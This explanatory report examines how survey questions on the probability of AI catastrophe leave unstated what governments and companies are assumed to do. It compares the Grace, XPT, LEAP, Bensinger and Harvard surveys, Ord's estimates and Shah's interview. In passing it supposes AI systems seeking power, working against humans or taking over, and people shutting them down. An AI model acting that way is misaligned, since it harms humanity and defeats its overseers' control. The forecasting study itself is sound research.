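# How questions about AI catastrophe should state what society is assumed to do

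## What does a probability of AI catastrophe assume about society's response?

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The outcome in question is often an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published such estimates for years, ranging from below 0.01% to above 99%. There are no past cases to calculate from, so the estimates come from elicitation, a planned procedure for asking people for probabilities that express their judgement. The procedure may be a single survey question or something more elaborate, such as a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the rest of the group answered, and revise their answers.

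Whether such a catastrophe happens depends partly on what people do to prevent it. A societal response is anything governments, companies, researchers or the public do that changes the risk, from safety research to regulation to a halt in development. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord lists several early examples: American export controls on advanced computer chips, the Bletchley Declaration on AI, signed by 28 countries and the European Union in 2023, and the national AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States then founded. The United States aimed the chip controls at China's AI industry, not at preventing extinction, but they still count because a response is defined by its effect on the risk. A much stronger response would be a treaty like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*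 (2025). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

Someone who gives a probability of catastrophe must therefore have some view, perhaps a vague one, about which of these things will happen. People usually give the number without stating that view. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". His post set no condition on what anyone does in that decade. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), also gave no condition. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, introduced the number as the chance "without proper safeguards".

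Those three words change what the number measures. If Hubinger meant a forecast that allows for safeguards, and if safeguards help, the risk without them is higher than the number in the post. If Hubinger meant the risk without safeguards, the forecast is lower, by an amount that depends on how likely the safeguards are. Safeguards were under political debate at the time. Maxwell also mentions a letter from more than 1,300 AI workers urging the US government to slow development, a British politician's call for a multinational treaty, and a bill in Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act.

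Formal surveys can also leave society's response unstated. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question's wording left each researcher to decide how society would respond to the danger.

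### Three quantities and the identity that links them

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(A | B) and read as "the probability of A given B". Ord's estimate for AI includes one. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), an interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, Ord put the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50%, and the chance of losing control of the future if it does at 20%. Multiplying the two gives 10%. The 20% is conditional on a technological development, but a probability can also be conditional on what society does.

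Let C stand for a catastrophe by some date, and R for a response that goes beyond a baseline. The baseline is the effort, policy or practice with which people compare any "new" or "additional" intervention. A common choice is business as usual, in which present practice continues, though studies define it differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, defined business as usual as organisations and governments keeping their existing practices and adding no further measures specific to AI.

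The no-new-intervention figure is the probability of catastrophe if society adds nothing to the stated baseline, or P(C | not R). The all-things-considered figure is the probability of catastrophe with every response the respondent expects already included, which is simply P(C). The response probability, P(R), is the probability that a defined response takes place by a stated date. An elementary rule of probability connects them:

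P(C) = P(C | R) P(R) + P(C | not R) P(not R)

The overall risk is an average of the risk with a response and the risk without one, each weighted by how likely that situation is. The fourth quantity in the equation, P(C | R), is the risk that remains after a response. The other three quantities determine it, provided that the probability of a response is above zero.

P(C | not R) equals the no-new-intervention figure only if R covers every addition to the baseline. If R instead means "the major powers sign a treaty by 2035", then "not R" includes futures without a treaty in which many countries license AI developers and laboratories spend ten times as much on safety. The equation still holds, but P(C | not R) is now the risk without a treaty, which may be considerably lower than the risk with no new intervention. A broad R also has a drawback, because P(C | R) then averages over everything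 from a modest reporting rule to a worldwide halt.

"All-things-considered" is also used in this literature to mean "after weighing other people's opinions". *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), a personal estimate on an online forum, uses it this way. It combines the writer's own figure of 42.22% with the median of 0.88% from a group of forecasters with strong track records, gives the forecasters 60% of the weight, and calls the resulting 17.42% "all-things-considered". In this report, the phrase means only that an estimate includes society's expected responses.

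### Two forecasters who both say 15%

Forecaster A thinks the risk is 20% without a response and 10% with one, and that a response is 50% likely. Forecaster B thinks the risk is 55% without a response and 5% with one, and that a response is 80% likely. The equation gives 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.15 for A and 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.15 for B.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
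| Risk with no response | 20% | 55% |
| Risk with a response | 10% | 5% |
| Probability of a response | 50% | 80% |
| All-things-considered figure | 15% | 15% |

A and B disagree about the danger, the remedy and the politics, but a survey that asked only for a single probability of catastrophe would get the same number from both. B thinks that AI on its present course is more likely than not to end in catastrophe, and is fairly calm only because B expects governments and companies to act and expects the action to work. A thinks the danger is smaller and the remedy less effective, and gives even odds that governments and companies will act.

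The disagreement becomes visible when A and B learn whether society will respond. If they learn that it won't, A's figure rises from 15% to 20% and B's rises to 55%. Someone who knew only the earlier numbers might conclude that B had changed their mind about AI, when B had only learned something about politics.

The two also give different advice. Take a minister who could raise the probability of a response by ten percentage points. On A's numbers that lowers the risk from 15% to 14%. On B's it lowers the risk from 15% to 10%, a gain five times as large. (This treats the gap between the two conditional risks as the effect of the response, which is a further assumption, since responses may be more likely in worlds that were more dangerous to begin with.)

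A single number can also make people look further apart on AI than they are. A third forecaster might agree with B that the probability of catastrophe is 55% without a response from society and 5% with one, but think a response only 20% likely. This forecaster's overall probability would be 45%, three times B's. The two disagree only about how likely society is to act, but a reader might take B for an optimist about AI and the third forecaster for a pessimist.

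When the question doesn't state what society is assumed to do, B can honestly answer either 15%, which is B's forecast, or 55%, which is B's estimate if society stays on its present course. If a hundred people answer and some interpret the question one way and some the other, their answers will differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they understood the question differently.

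### Ord's revolver

Ord is unusual in stating this assumption. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all sources within the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and wrote that the estimates already allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks. Ord put the risk from AI that does not share human aims at about 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, with other threats making up the rest.

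Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that 1 in 6 is "not a business as usual estimate". Ord's best guess rises to about 1 in 3 if humanity keeps mostly ignoring the risks as its power grows. Business as usual here means continuing roughly the present level of effort rather than making no effort, as Koehler checked with Ord during the interview. Ord compares the situation to Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. On the present course, two chambers hold bullets. Humanity will probably remove one bullet before pulling the trigger, and could remove both if it really tried.

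Ord expected society to respond largely out of fright, as AI and biotechnology matured and people saw near misses and signs of the technologies' power that they could not ignore. Ord also hoped that argument would prompt some of the response earlier, so the estimate might itself change the outcome it predicts. Ord kept 1 in 6 as the main estimate partly because business as usual, which the 1 in 3 estimate assumes, is hard to define. But Ord also wondered whether 1 in 3 should be the headline, because it measures all the risk that humanity could remove.

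Ord's two figures supply P(C) and P(C | not R), but not the other two quantities in the equation. The risk falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6 if a response is certain to come and removes one of the two bullets, if it has an even chance of coming and removes both, or if it is 80% likely and leaves a risk of 1 in 8. The wording of the image fits best with a likely response that removes about half the risk, but the numbers alone are equally consistent with the view that humanity will either solve the problem completely or do nothing. The business-as-usual risk from AI can't be worked out from these figures either, because the doubling applies to the total risk and need not apply equally to each part.

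All these numbers are rough. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA quotes Ord's warning that each estimate in the book "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and doubts that even this range is wide enough. The gap between Ord's two totals still matters, although it is only a factor of 2, because he based both on the same beliefs about the hazards. An error in those beliefs would tend to raise or lower both totals together, leaving the ratio between them much the same.

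When Ord revisited the estimates in 2024, none had changed much. For AI, Ord counted better governance as good news and the race between companies as bad news, and called the overall picture mixed. New policies may also have little effect on such an estimate because, as the equation suggests, a forecaster who already expected a response learns little when it happens.

### The complaint about p(doom)

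"P(doom)" is an informal name for an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. It began as shorthand on internet forums and reached the newspapers in 2023. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King objected that people use the term for different events and different spans of time, sometimes the whole future. A reader commenting on the post raised an ambiguity King had not mentioned, which is that p(doom) "isn't conditioned on anything we actually do about AI risk". The commenter wrote that the chance of doom might be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody does anything, and that quoting one number makes the danger look like a constant of physics and encourages fatalism.

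Taken literally, the complaint is only half right. An all-things-considered probability does depend on what people do, because it averages over their possible responses. But it doesn't show how much the risk varies with the response. B's 15% looks like a fixed hazard, and nobody could guess from it that the probability varies by fifty percentage points depending on how society responds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, dislikes p(doom) for a similar reason. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he writes "You want action-conditional doom" and warns that people with the same number may have very different models, as A and B do. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Several readers found that question no clearer. One asked whose policy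 he meant, since a United Nations treaty, an American regulation and a company's internal rule are very different things. Another pointed out that policies reduce risks but seldom eliminate them, so a respondent would have to know whether "prevent" means a risk of 10%, 1% or zero.

The person who reposted the thread suggested, more modestly, that people at least separate the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the probability of doom all things considered. One reader replied that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could greatly overstate the risk, and that others would quote it as a forecast. That is a real danger, because a condition can easily be dropped or added from one report to the next, as happened with Hubinger's number. But it seems a better reason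 to always print the two figures together than to never ask for the first.

### Three ways to state the assumption

A survey can ask each respondent for two probabilities, one assuming no new intervention and one including every intervention the respondent expects. If A answers 20% and 15%, and B answers 55% and 15%, the first figures show that they disagree about the danger. As with Ord's pair, the answers don't show whether B expects a remedy to be highly effective or politicians to act dependably. The first figure also means little unless the survey defines the baseline.

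Another design specifies the response in the question, for example by asking for the risk if governments adopt a certain treaty by a certain date. If the treaty is the response A and B had in mind, A says 10% and B says 5%. The description has to be exact enough for both to imagine the same treaty, but each added detail makes it less likely that events will match it.

The survey can also ask separately how likely the response is, which gives 50% for A and 80% for B. This question needs a deadline and a test of whether the response has happened. It also needs to separate whether people act from whether their action works. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* combines the two in its 30% chance that humans would identify a misaligned AI and stop it from taking over. B's 80% covers only whether the response happens. Together with B's other two answers, a 55% risk without a response and a 15% risk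 overall, it implies that B puts the risk after a response at 5%: (0.15 − 0.55 × 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.05.

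## What do existing surveys tell respondents to assume?

Most surveys of AI risk use none of these designs. Their questions define the catastrophe, often set a deadline, and leave each respondent to decide what governments, companies and researchers will do in the meantime. When a question does include a condition, it is usually about the technology, such as how fast AI improves.

### The surveys of AI researchers

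The 5% median that many reports quote comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those contacted.

One question does include an assumption about the world. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their combined forecast gave even odds of reaching this point by 2047. Other respondents answered a companion question, without that instruction, about when machines could take over every occupation.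 Their combined forecast gave even odds by 2116.

The two milestones are so similar that a 69-year gap is hard to explain. Grace and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, that people who answered the companion question allowed for disruption to science. But those people had also just worked through a list of particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have changed how they thought about automation. The survey therefore can't show how much the instruction itself changed the answers.

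The extinction questions include no such instruction. Each respondent saw one of three versions, all asking for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause and time span in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
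| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The versions differ in the cause of the catastrophe and the time span, but none mentions regulation, safety research or a halt to development. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace, who leads it, calls the finding of at least 5% "robust across question variants". That is fair for cause and time span, but the variants don't show how answers would change if the question described society's response.

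The second row of the table also illustrates a risk of adding such a description. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so its probability should be no higher than that in the first row. Yet its median was twice as high, at 10% compared with 5%, and the 2022 wave produced the same two medians. Naming a particular danger may have made it easier to imagine. A clause about a treaty or a pause could have a similar effect, in which case some of the change in answers would come from mentioning the response rather than from beliefs about what it would do.

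The survey also asked almost everyone how good or bad the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be, assuming it "will at some point exist". The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. The assumption rules out a permanent ban on such machines, so respondents who think humanity might impose one have to set that possibility aside here, though they can count it when answering the extinction questions. The timeline question may also rule out a government order to stop AI research, since a respondent could regard one as a "major negative disruption" to science.

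Elsewhere in the survey, the researchers did use present effort as a baseline. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to how much it does now, and 70% of respondents said more. But respondents could give this answer whether or not they expected society to follow that advice, and the extinction questions would not show which they expected.

The 2024 wave may not settle the matter, because AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word to track changes over time. Its page still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The group tests new questions on people who think aloud as they answer, which would be an easy way to find out what respondents assume about governments and laboratories.

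### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, made and revised their forecasts over four stages. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the organisers, they included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing at least 10% of the population within five years. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the median forecasts for such a catastrophe as 12% among experts and 2% among superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

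The definition of catastrophe includes a death toll and a period but no assumption about policy. Tournament forecasters who want to be accurate have to predict what will actually happen, including what governments and companies will do, so a superforecaster's 2% probably takes those actions into account. The experts may have done the same, though people who study a hazard for a living may also be used to describing how bad it would be if nobody dealt with it.

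This ambiguity could explain only some of the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If the first group had ignored all new responses, the second had included them, and the two otherwise agreed, the expected responses would have to remove more than 99% of the risk. Hardly anyone believes that, so most of a gap this size must come from real disagreement about AI.

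The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves, which surveyed 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public. None of these waves included a question about a catastrophe.

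The panel's organisers give forecasters background information, past data and detailed rules for deciding the outcome, partly to leave less room for differing interpretations. They still had to discard a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. A one-sentence question about extinction leaves far more room for interpretation.

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents gave probabilities under two scenarios. In one, progress by 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

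| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These probabilities are conditional only on the speed of progress. Someone who answers 10% for the rapid world still has to guess what governments and companies would do over the following seventy years. The speed of progress can also depend on society's response. AI might still be only an assistant in 2030 because the technology stalled, or because governments held it back. If governments held it back, the 2% partly measures how safe the world is after a strong response, so the difference between 2% and 10% isn't just the danger that faster technology adds.

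The two rows also can't easily be combined into one overall risk, because that would require the risk in LEAP's third, "moderate" scenario and the probability of each scenario. In the first LEAP report, the panel predicted what share of its own members would choose each description at the end of 2030, giving 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. These figures can be mistaken for the probabilities of the scenarios, but someone certain that progress will be rapid could still expect only 80% of the panel to call it that. A reader raised the problem in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute then corrected the wording of the 23% figure.

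A separate question in the ninth wave asked how likely the United States, Britain or the European Union was to restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute says this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The institute's report gives the same panel's forecasts of this response and of the risks, but it doesn't estimate the risk if a government does restrict a release, so readers can't tell whether the experts think a restriction would change the risk.

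The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried linking questions in this way between May 2022 and October 2023, when it experimented with conditional trees. In these, forecasters answer a question assuming that some earlier event has or hasn't happened. One event in its AI tree was people shutting down an AI system before 2050 because it had sought power.

### Agreement with statements

Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 111 AI experts, mostly academics, rated their agreement with nine statements, out of 1,090 people invited. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated".

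If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both. Those answers can be consistent. One person may think the danger would be serious if researchers ignored it, but that they won't, so public warnings are exaggerated. Another may think the danger is small but worth a little attention. The statements don't specify a level of effort to address the danger, so an agreement scale has the same gap as a question about probability, and the gap is harder to notice because no number is attached.

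Another statement in Field's list is directly about how people could respond: "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". About 35% agreed. This measures whether respondents think people could turn AIs off, but not whether they expect anyone to do so in time.

### Surveys that state the assumption

A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 needed only one extra sentence to tell respondents what to assume about outside intervention. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience before and after a talk by Soares on the danger of superintelligence. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the first AI Impacts extinction question and added a request to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose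 from seven probability ranges. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The added sentence is only one possible reason why the first of these medians is higher than the AI researchers' 5%. Kestin and Soares say that it may have pushed estimates upward, but they also list other explanations. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the answer format was different, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys. The sentence can't explain the rise during the evening, because it appeared in both rounds.

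In the added sentence, "external intervention" clearly covers regulation, but not what the companies do themselves. One respondent might imagine companies that voluntarily spend heavily on safety, and another might imagine a reckless race. It is also unclear whether "unimpeded" means under the rules in force in March 2026 or under fewer rules.

Even the paper's abstract partly omits the condition. It first describes the survey as being about "unimpeded AI development", but then reports a 70% median for "the probability of existential risk from advanced AI".

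### Sorting published estimates

The same difficulty arises in Aird (2020), a public database of existential risk estimates that different people made for different purposes. The database, last updated in May 2020, has one sheet for "unconditional" estimates and another for "conditional" ones. Aird warned that it is often hard to know exactly what someone is estimating, or "what other conditions are perhaps being assumed".

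Two surveys of AI experts are on different sheets. The unconditional sheet lists a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, taken from the first AI Impacts survey. The conditional sheet lists 18%, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, because it told respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist. The AI Impacts question includes the same assumption, at least in its 2023 version, and AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged since 2016. The 18% is also a mean, whereas the 5% is a median. A reader who relied on the sheets' labels might think that the condition had more than tripled the risk.

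Another weakness of the labels is that "unconditional" covers both Toby Ord's estimates, which allow for society's response, and many estimates whose makers may or may not have considered future efforts at all. Aird lists Ord's total of 1 in 6 as unconditional and quotes, in a separate note, Ord's explanation that the figures already allow for society's response. Aird also wondered whether the two bullets in Ord's revolver amounted to a business-as-usual estimate of 2 in 6, but left that figure off the conditional sheet because Aird couldn't tell whether Ord meant the bullets as numbers or as "somewhat poetic illustrations".

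Only one of the four AI estimates on the conditional sheet, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, has a condition about what people do. Aird lists Shah's estimate of the risk from AI systems working against humans as about 5% unconditionally, and about 10% without "additional intervention by longtermists" (people who give great weight to humanity's distant future). Aird adds that Shah may have meant no intervention by longtermists at all, which would also exclude the work they already do. On either reading, governments and companies can still respond, so the 10% isn't a no-new-intervention figure in the sense used here. Aird also cautions that Shah may not have meant the original comments very literally, and thinks Shah later raised the two numbers to about 9% and 15%.

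The database also points to a set of interviews from around 2011, which Aird had not yet examined. The interviewer asked for the probability of human extinction if someone creates AI that can modify itself and is "not provably non-dangerous". This is an unusually early example of a question with a condition about safety. It rules out a proof that the system is harmless but leaves open whether developers use weaker safeguards or governments step in.

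### The wordings compared

| Instrument | Stated assumption about society's response | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, timeline question | Science continues without major negative disruption | Whether a government halt to AI research counts as disruption |
| Grace and colleagues, extinction questions | None | Whether to include expected regulation, safety work or a halt |
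| Grace and colleagues, long-run impact question | None, but the machines will exist | Every response except a permanent ban |
| Persuasion Tournament, AI catastrophe | None in the definition | Whether all the experts included expected responses, as a forecast normally would |
| LEAP, ninth wave, AI catastrophe | None, but progress is slow or rapid | What society does in each world, and whether regulation caused the slow progress |
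| Field | None | What level of effort makes the risks "overstated" |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Companies proceed largely without external intervention | The companies' own safety work, and whether existing rules stay in force |

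## Do respondents fill the gap in different ways?

People may answer these questions differently because they expect different things of governments and companies. It may also be because some factor the response they expect into their answers and others leave it out.

A survey that collects only numbers can't distinguish these cases. The evidence has to come from people who explained their numbers, and most of it is informal.

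### Rohin Shah's 90%

The best-documented case is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the transcript of an August 2019 discussion about why AI might turn out to be safe. Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke with three interviewers. One asked how likely it was that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research", and added "or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90%, worried aloud that 90% was too confident, but settled on 90%.

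The interviewers' summary, printed above the transcript, uses the 90% for a narrower outcome and a different condition. There, it is the chance that AI will not cause human extinction by working against humans, even without additional intervention from "current longtermists". Bergal's short post that October, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019), gives the 90% as the chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention".

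| Version of the 90% | Who is assumed to do nothing more | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's question | "Us", by doing safety research or something like it | Things go well |
| Summary of the transcript | Current longtermists | AI doesn't cause extinction by working against humans |
| Bergal's post | Not stated | AI systems are safe |

Shah's 90% depends on society responding to the risk, although anyone who saw only the last version could reasonably take it for a figure that assumes no new intervention. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways first, and that researchers would then properly fix the faults. As a precedent he mentioned the large amount of research on fairness that began once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. He also expected the institutions building AI to be careful, because extinction would be as bad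 for them as for everyone else. When he imagined AI leaping from below human level to far above it within a week, which would leave little time to correct anything, he put the chance of doom at around 70% or more, though he trusted that number even less than the others.

Commenting on Bergal's post, Wei Dai set the three versions side by side and complained that published estimates are hard to compare because everyone includes different things in the risk. Dai pointed out that if the 90% applied to all three versions, there would be almost no chance of AI causing a disaster short of extinction, which seemed far too optimistic to Dai. Dai hoped some organisation would run a survey to collect comparable estimates. Shah answered that the version about longtermists was the best of the three.

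The interviewer had asked about things going well in general, but Shah considered only AI that works against humans. He explained that the words "without additional intervention by us doing safety research" made him think of the danger he expected safety research to address. The condition about safety research had therefore changed which catastrophe he was estimating. Adding a clause about regulation to a survey might likewise lead respondents to think mainly of the dangers that regulation could prevent.

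In the same discussion Shah converted the 90% into a risk of 1 in 10 with no action from longtermists and, supposing that their action could halve it, 1 in 20 overall. Toby Ord's estimate for AI was also about 1 in 10, but it already included society's response and the chance that nobody builds AI more intelligent than humans this century. If somebody does build it, Ord's figure is 1 in 5, while Shah's would be only slightly above 1 in 20. Ord's estimate is therefore about four times Shah's when both use the same assumptions.

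Shah later became more pessimistic about worlds where AI advances in a sudden jump, so he added about five percentage points to the first figure and four to the second. This gives the 15% and 9% that appear in Aird's database. The new figures imply that longtermists' action removes 40% of the risk instead of half, because it removes only one of the five added points.

Before this revision, a commenter had asked Shah about a world where longtermists acted much more than expected. Starting from the original 1 in 10, he guessed a risk of 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, or perhaps 1 in 1,000 if the action was very successful. So even when a question specifies who acts, there are at least three levels of action to choose from: none, the expected amount and an unusually large amount. The third could mean either that people try unusually hard or that they are unusually successful.

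These numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. Shah called the 1 in 20 "very made up", and said that at another time of day, or with slightly different words, he might have answered 80% or 95% instead of 90%. The episode does show that a condition can change between a conversation and its published summary, even when the same people produce both. But it is only one interview, and it mostly concerns how others reported an answer. A small survey from 2021 is more useful as evidence about respondents who all saw the same wording.

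### Bensinger's survey of safety researchers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The first question was about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The second was about the chance of the same outcome because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

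A note explained that respondents should judge "enough" by comparing our future with that of an otherwise similar world that makes a huge effort on safety research. In Bensinger's example, that world has ten thousand top researchers running as computer emulations of human brains, with the equivalent of 200 years to work on the problem well before anyone builds AI with human-level general abilities. The first question therefore asks for something close to the probability that our world suffers a disaster that a vast research programme would have averted, which differs from both the all-things-considered figure and the no-new-intervention figure. To answer it, respondents had to predict what our world will do and imagine what the other world would do.

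Respondents imagined different things. One, who answered 25% and 30%, reasoned that a civilisation capable of such a project must be willing to give up some competitiveness by "pausing everything" during the research, and that this willingness would let it remove most of the risk. Another found it hard to suppose, as Bensinger had asked, that nothing else about the world changed, because a world with so much technical research would probably also put far more effort into governance and ethics. A third had pictured a world that does "much better" than ours at safety research but does not make an ideal effort.

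Respondents also disagreed about whether ignoring good research counts as not doing enough of it. One, who gave 68% for the first question, included cases where some people do the necessary research and others don't know about it, don't care or apply it wrongly. Another left out work on deployment, and said this explained the large gap between answers of 20% and 50%. If researchers discovered how to make AI safe and a company didn't bother to use the method, the first respondent would count the resulting disaster under both questions, but the other would count it only under the second.

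The respondent who answered 15% to the first question and 30% to the second was much more hopeful about the outcome if the ten thousand researchers spend 200 years building the AI themselves than if they hand a blueprint to developers who may not follow it. The respondent assumed a blueprint when answering 15%. If the respondent had assumed that the researchers build the AI, the answer to the first question would have been about 30%, the same as the second. The same person, with the same beliefs about AI, could therefore have given either answer to the first question, depending on what the imagined response included.

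That is the clearest example in the survey of an answer that depends on how society is assumed to respond. Three other respondents gave a second number for a different reading of the question, but in all three cases the ambiguity was about the outcome.

| Answer given | What the other reading changes | Answer on the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (first question) | The researchers build the AI themselves | About 30% |
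| 50% (second question) | Leaves out futures where AI merely isn't capable enough to do what people want | About 15% |
| 56% (second question) | Takes "wanted/intended" literally, even where the deployers' aims are bad | About 38% |
| 96% (second question) | Leaves out disasters that careless deployers did nothing to avoid | About 85% |

Even the phrase "drastically less" was ambiguous. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while Ord reserves the term for the loss of most of it. Much of the spread in the 44 answers could therefore come from different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe, and the comments don't show how much comes from different assumptions about how society would respond.

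The comments also don't show how common each reading was. Leaving one was optional, and Bensinger noticed that people who gave high probabilities were more likely to leave a substantial comment. If respondents didn't say whether they had assumed a pause, the data contain only their probabilities.

Comparing Bensinger's survey with a similar one doesn't isolate the effect of what respondents assumed about society either, because the surveys differed in several other ways. Another team surveyed an overlapping group of researchers about existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean answer was 23%, compared with about 40% for Bensinger's second question. This was despite a definition that was in some ways broader, since it included misuse of AI and didn't require a failure of safety research. But the other team's respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%,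 whereas Bensinger let respondents give their own probability. Also, about 19% of Bensinger's respondents who gave an affiliation worked at his own institute, which is known for its pessimism, compared with 2% in the other survey.

### Forecasters who wrote down their reasons

The two Bensinger questions are unusual, and people might agree more easily on what an ordinary forecasting question means. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters worked in teams, and each team summarised the arguments behind its members' forecasts. Hadshar quotes many of these summaries.

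Several teams assume that society will respond to the danger. One argued that if an AI set out to kill everyone, the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan might all try to stop it, and that forecasts must account for this. Another reported that some members expected people to recognise the dangers early enough to prevent many of the imagined disasters. One member of that team thought that the countries where most AI researchers want to live could pass laws steering research in safer directions. A third team thought that safety work would keep growing and might produce breakthroughs.

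Other forecasters considered the response and expected it to fail. They wrote that safety research was not keeping pace with AI's abilities, that people might dismiss such a strange threat, or that AI might improve too quickly for anyone to regain control. According to one team's summary, its optimists thought that regulation and control would develop if AI became a risk, while its pessimists "did not seem to think that regulation was possible".

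That team's optimists and pessimists apparently understood the question the same way. Both were predicting what governments would do, but their predictions differed. Stating the assumption in the question would reveal such a disagreement, but there would be no misunderstanding to correct. Most of the quoted arguments about society's response are of this kind, which suggests that forecasters with months to discuss a question tend to include that response in their forecasts.

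Many other arguments in the summaries don't mention a response at all. Some forecasters doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down people in remote places, and others doubted that it would need Earth's resources when there are far more in space. These forecasters may still have considered what governments would do. A forecaster might allow for regulation without thinking it worth arguing about. The summaries also condense long discussions among many people, and Hadshar selected the quotations to illustrate arguments for and against the risk, so some mentions of a response may have been left out.

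The tournament's scoring rule is another reason for caution. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to check the long-range forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This gave forecasters a reason to read the question as they expected others to. A group could therefore settle on one interpretation without anyone writing it down, and it might not be the one the organisers intended.

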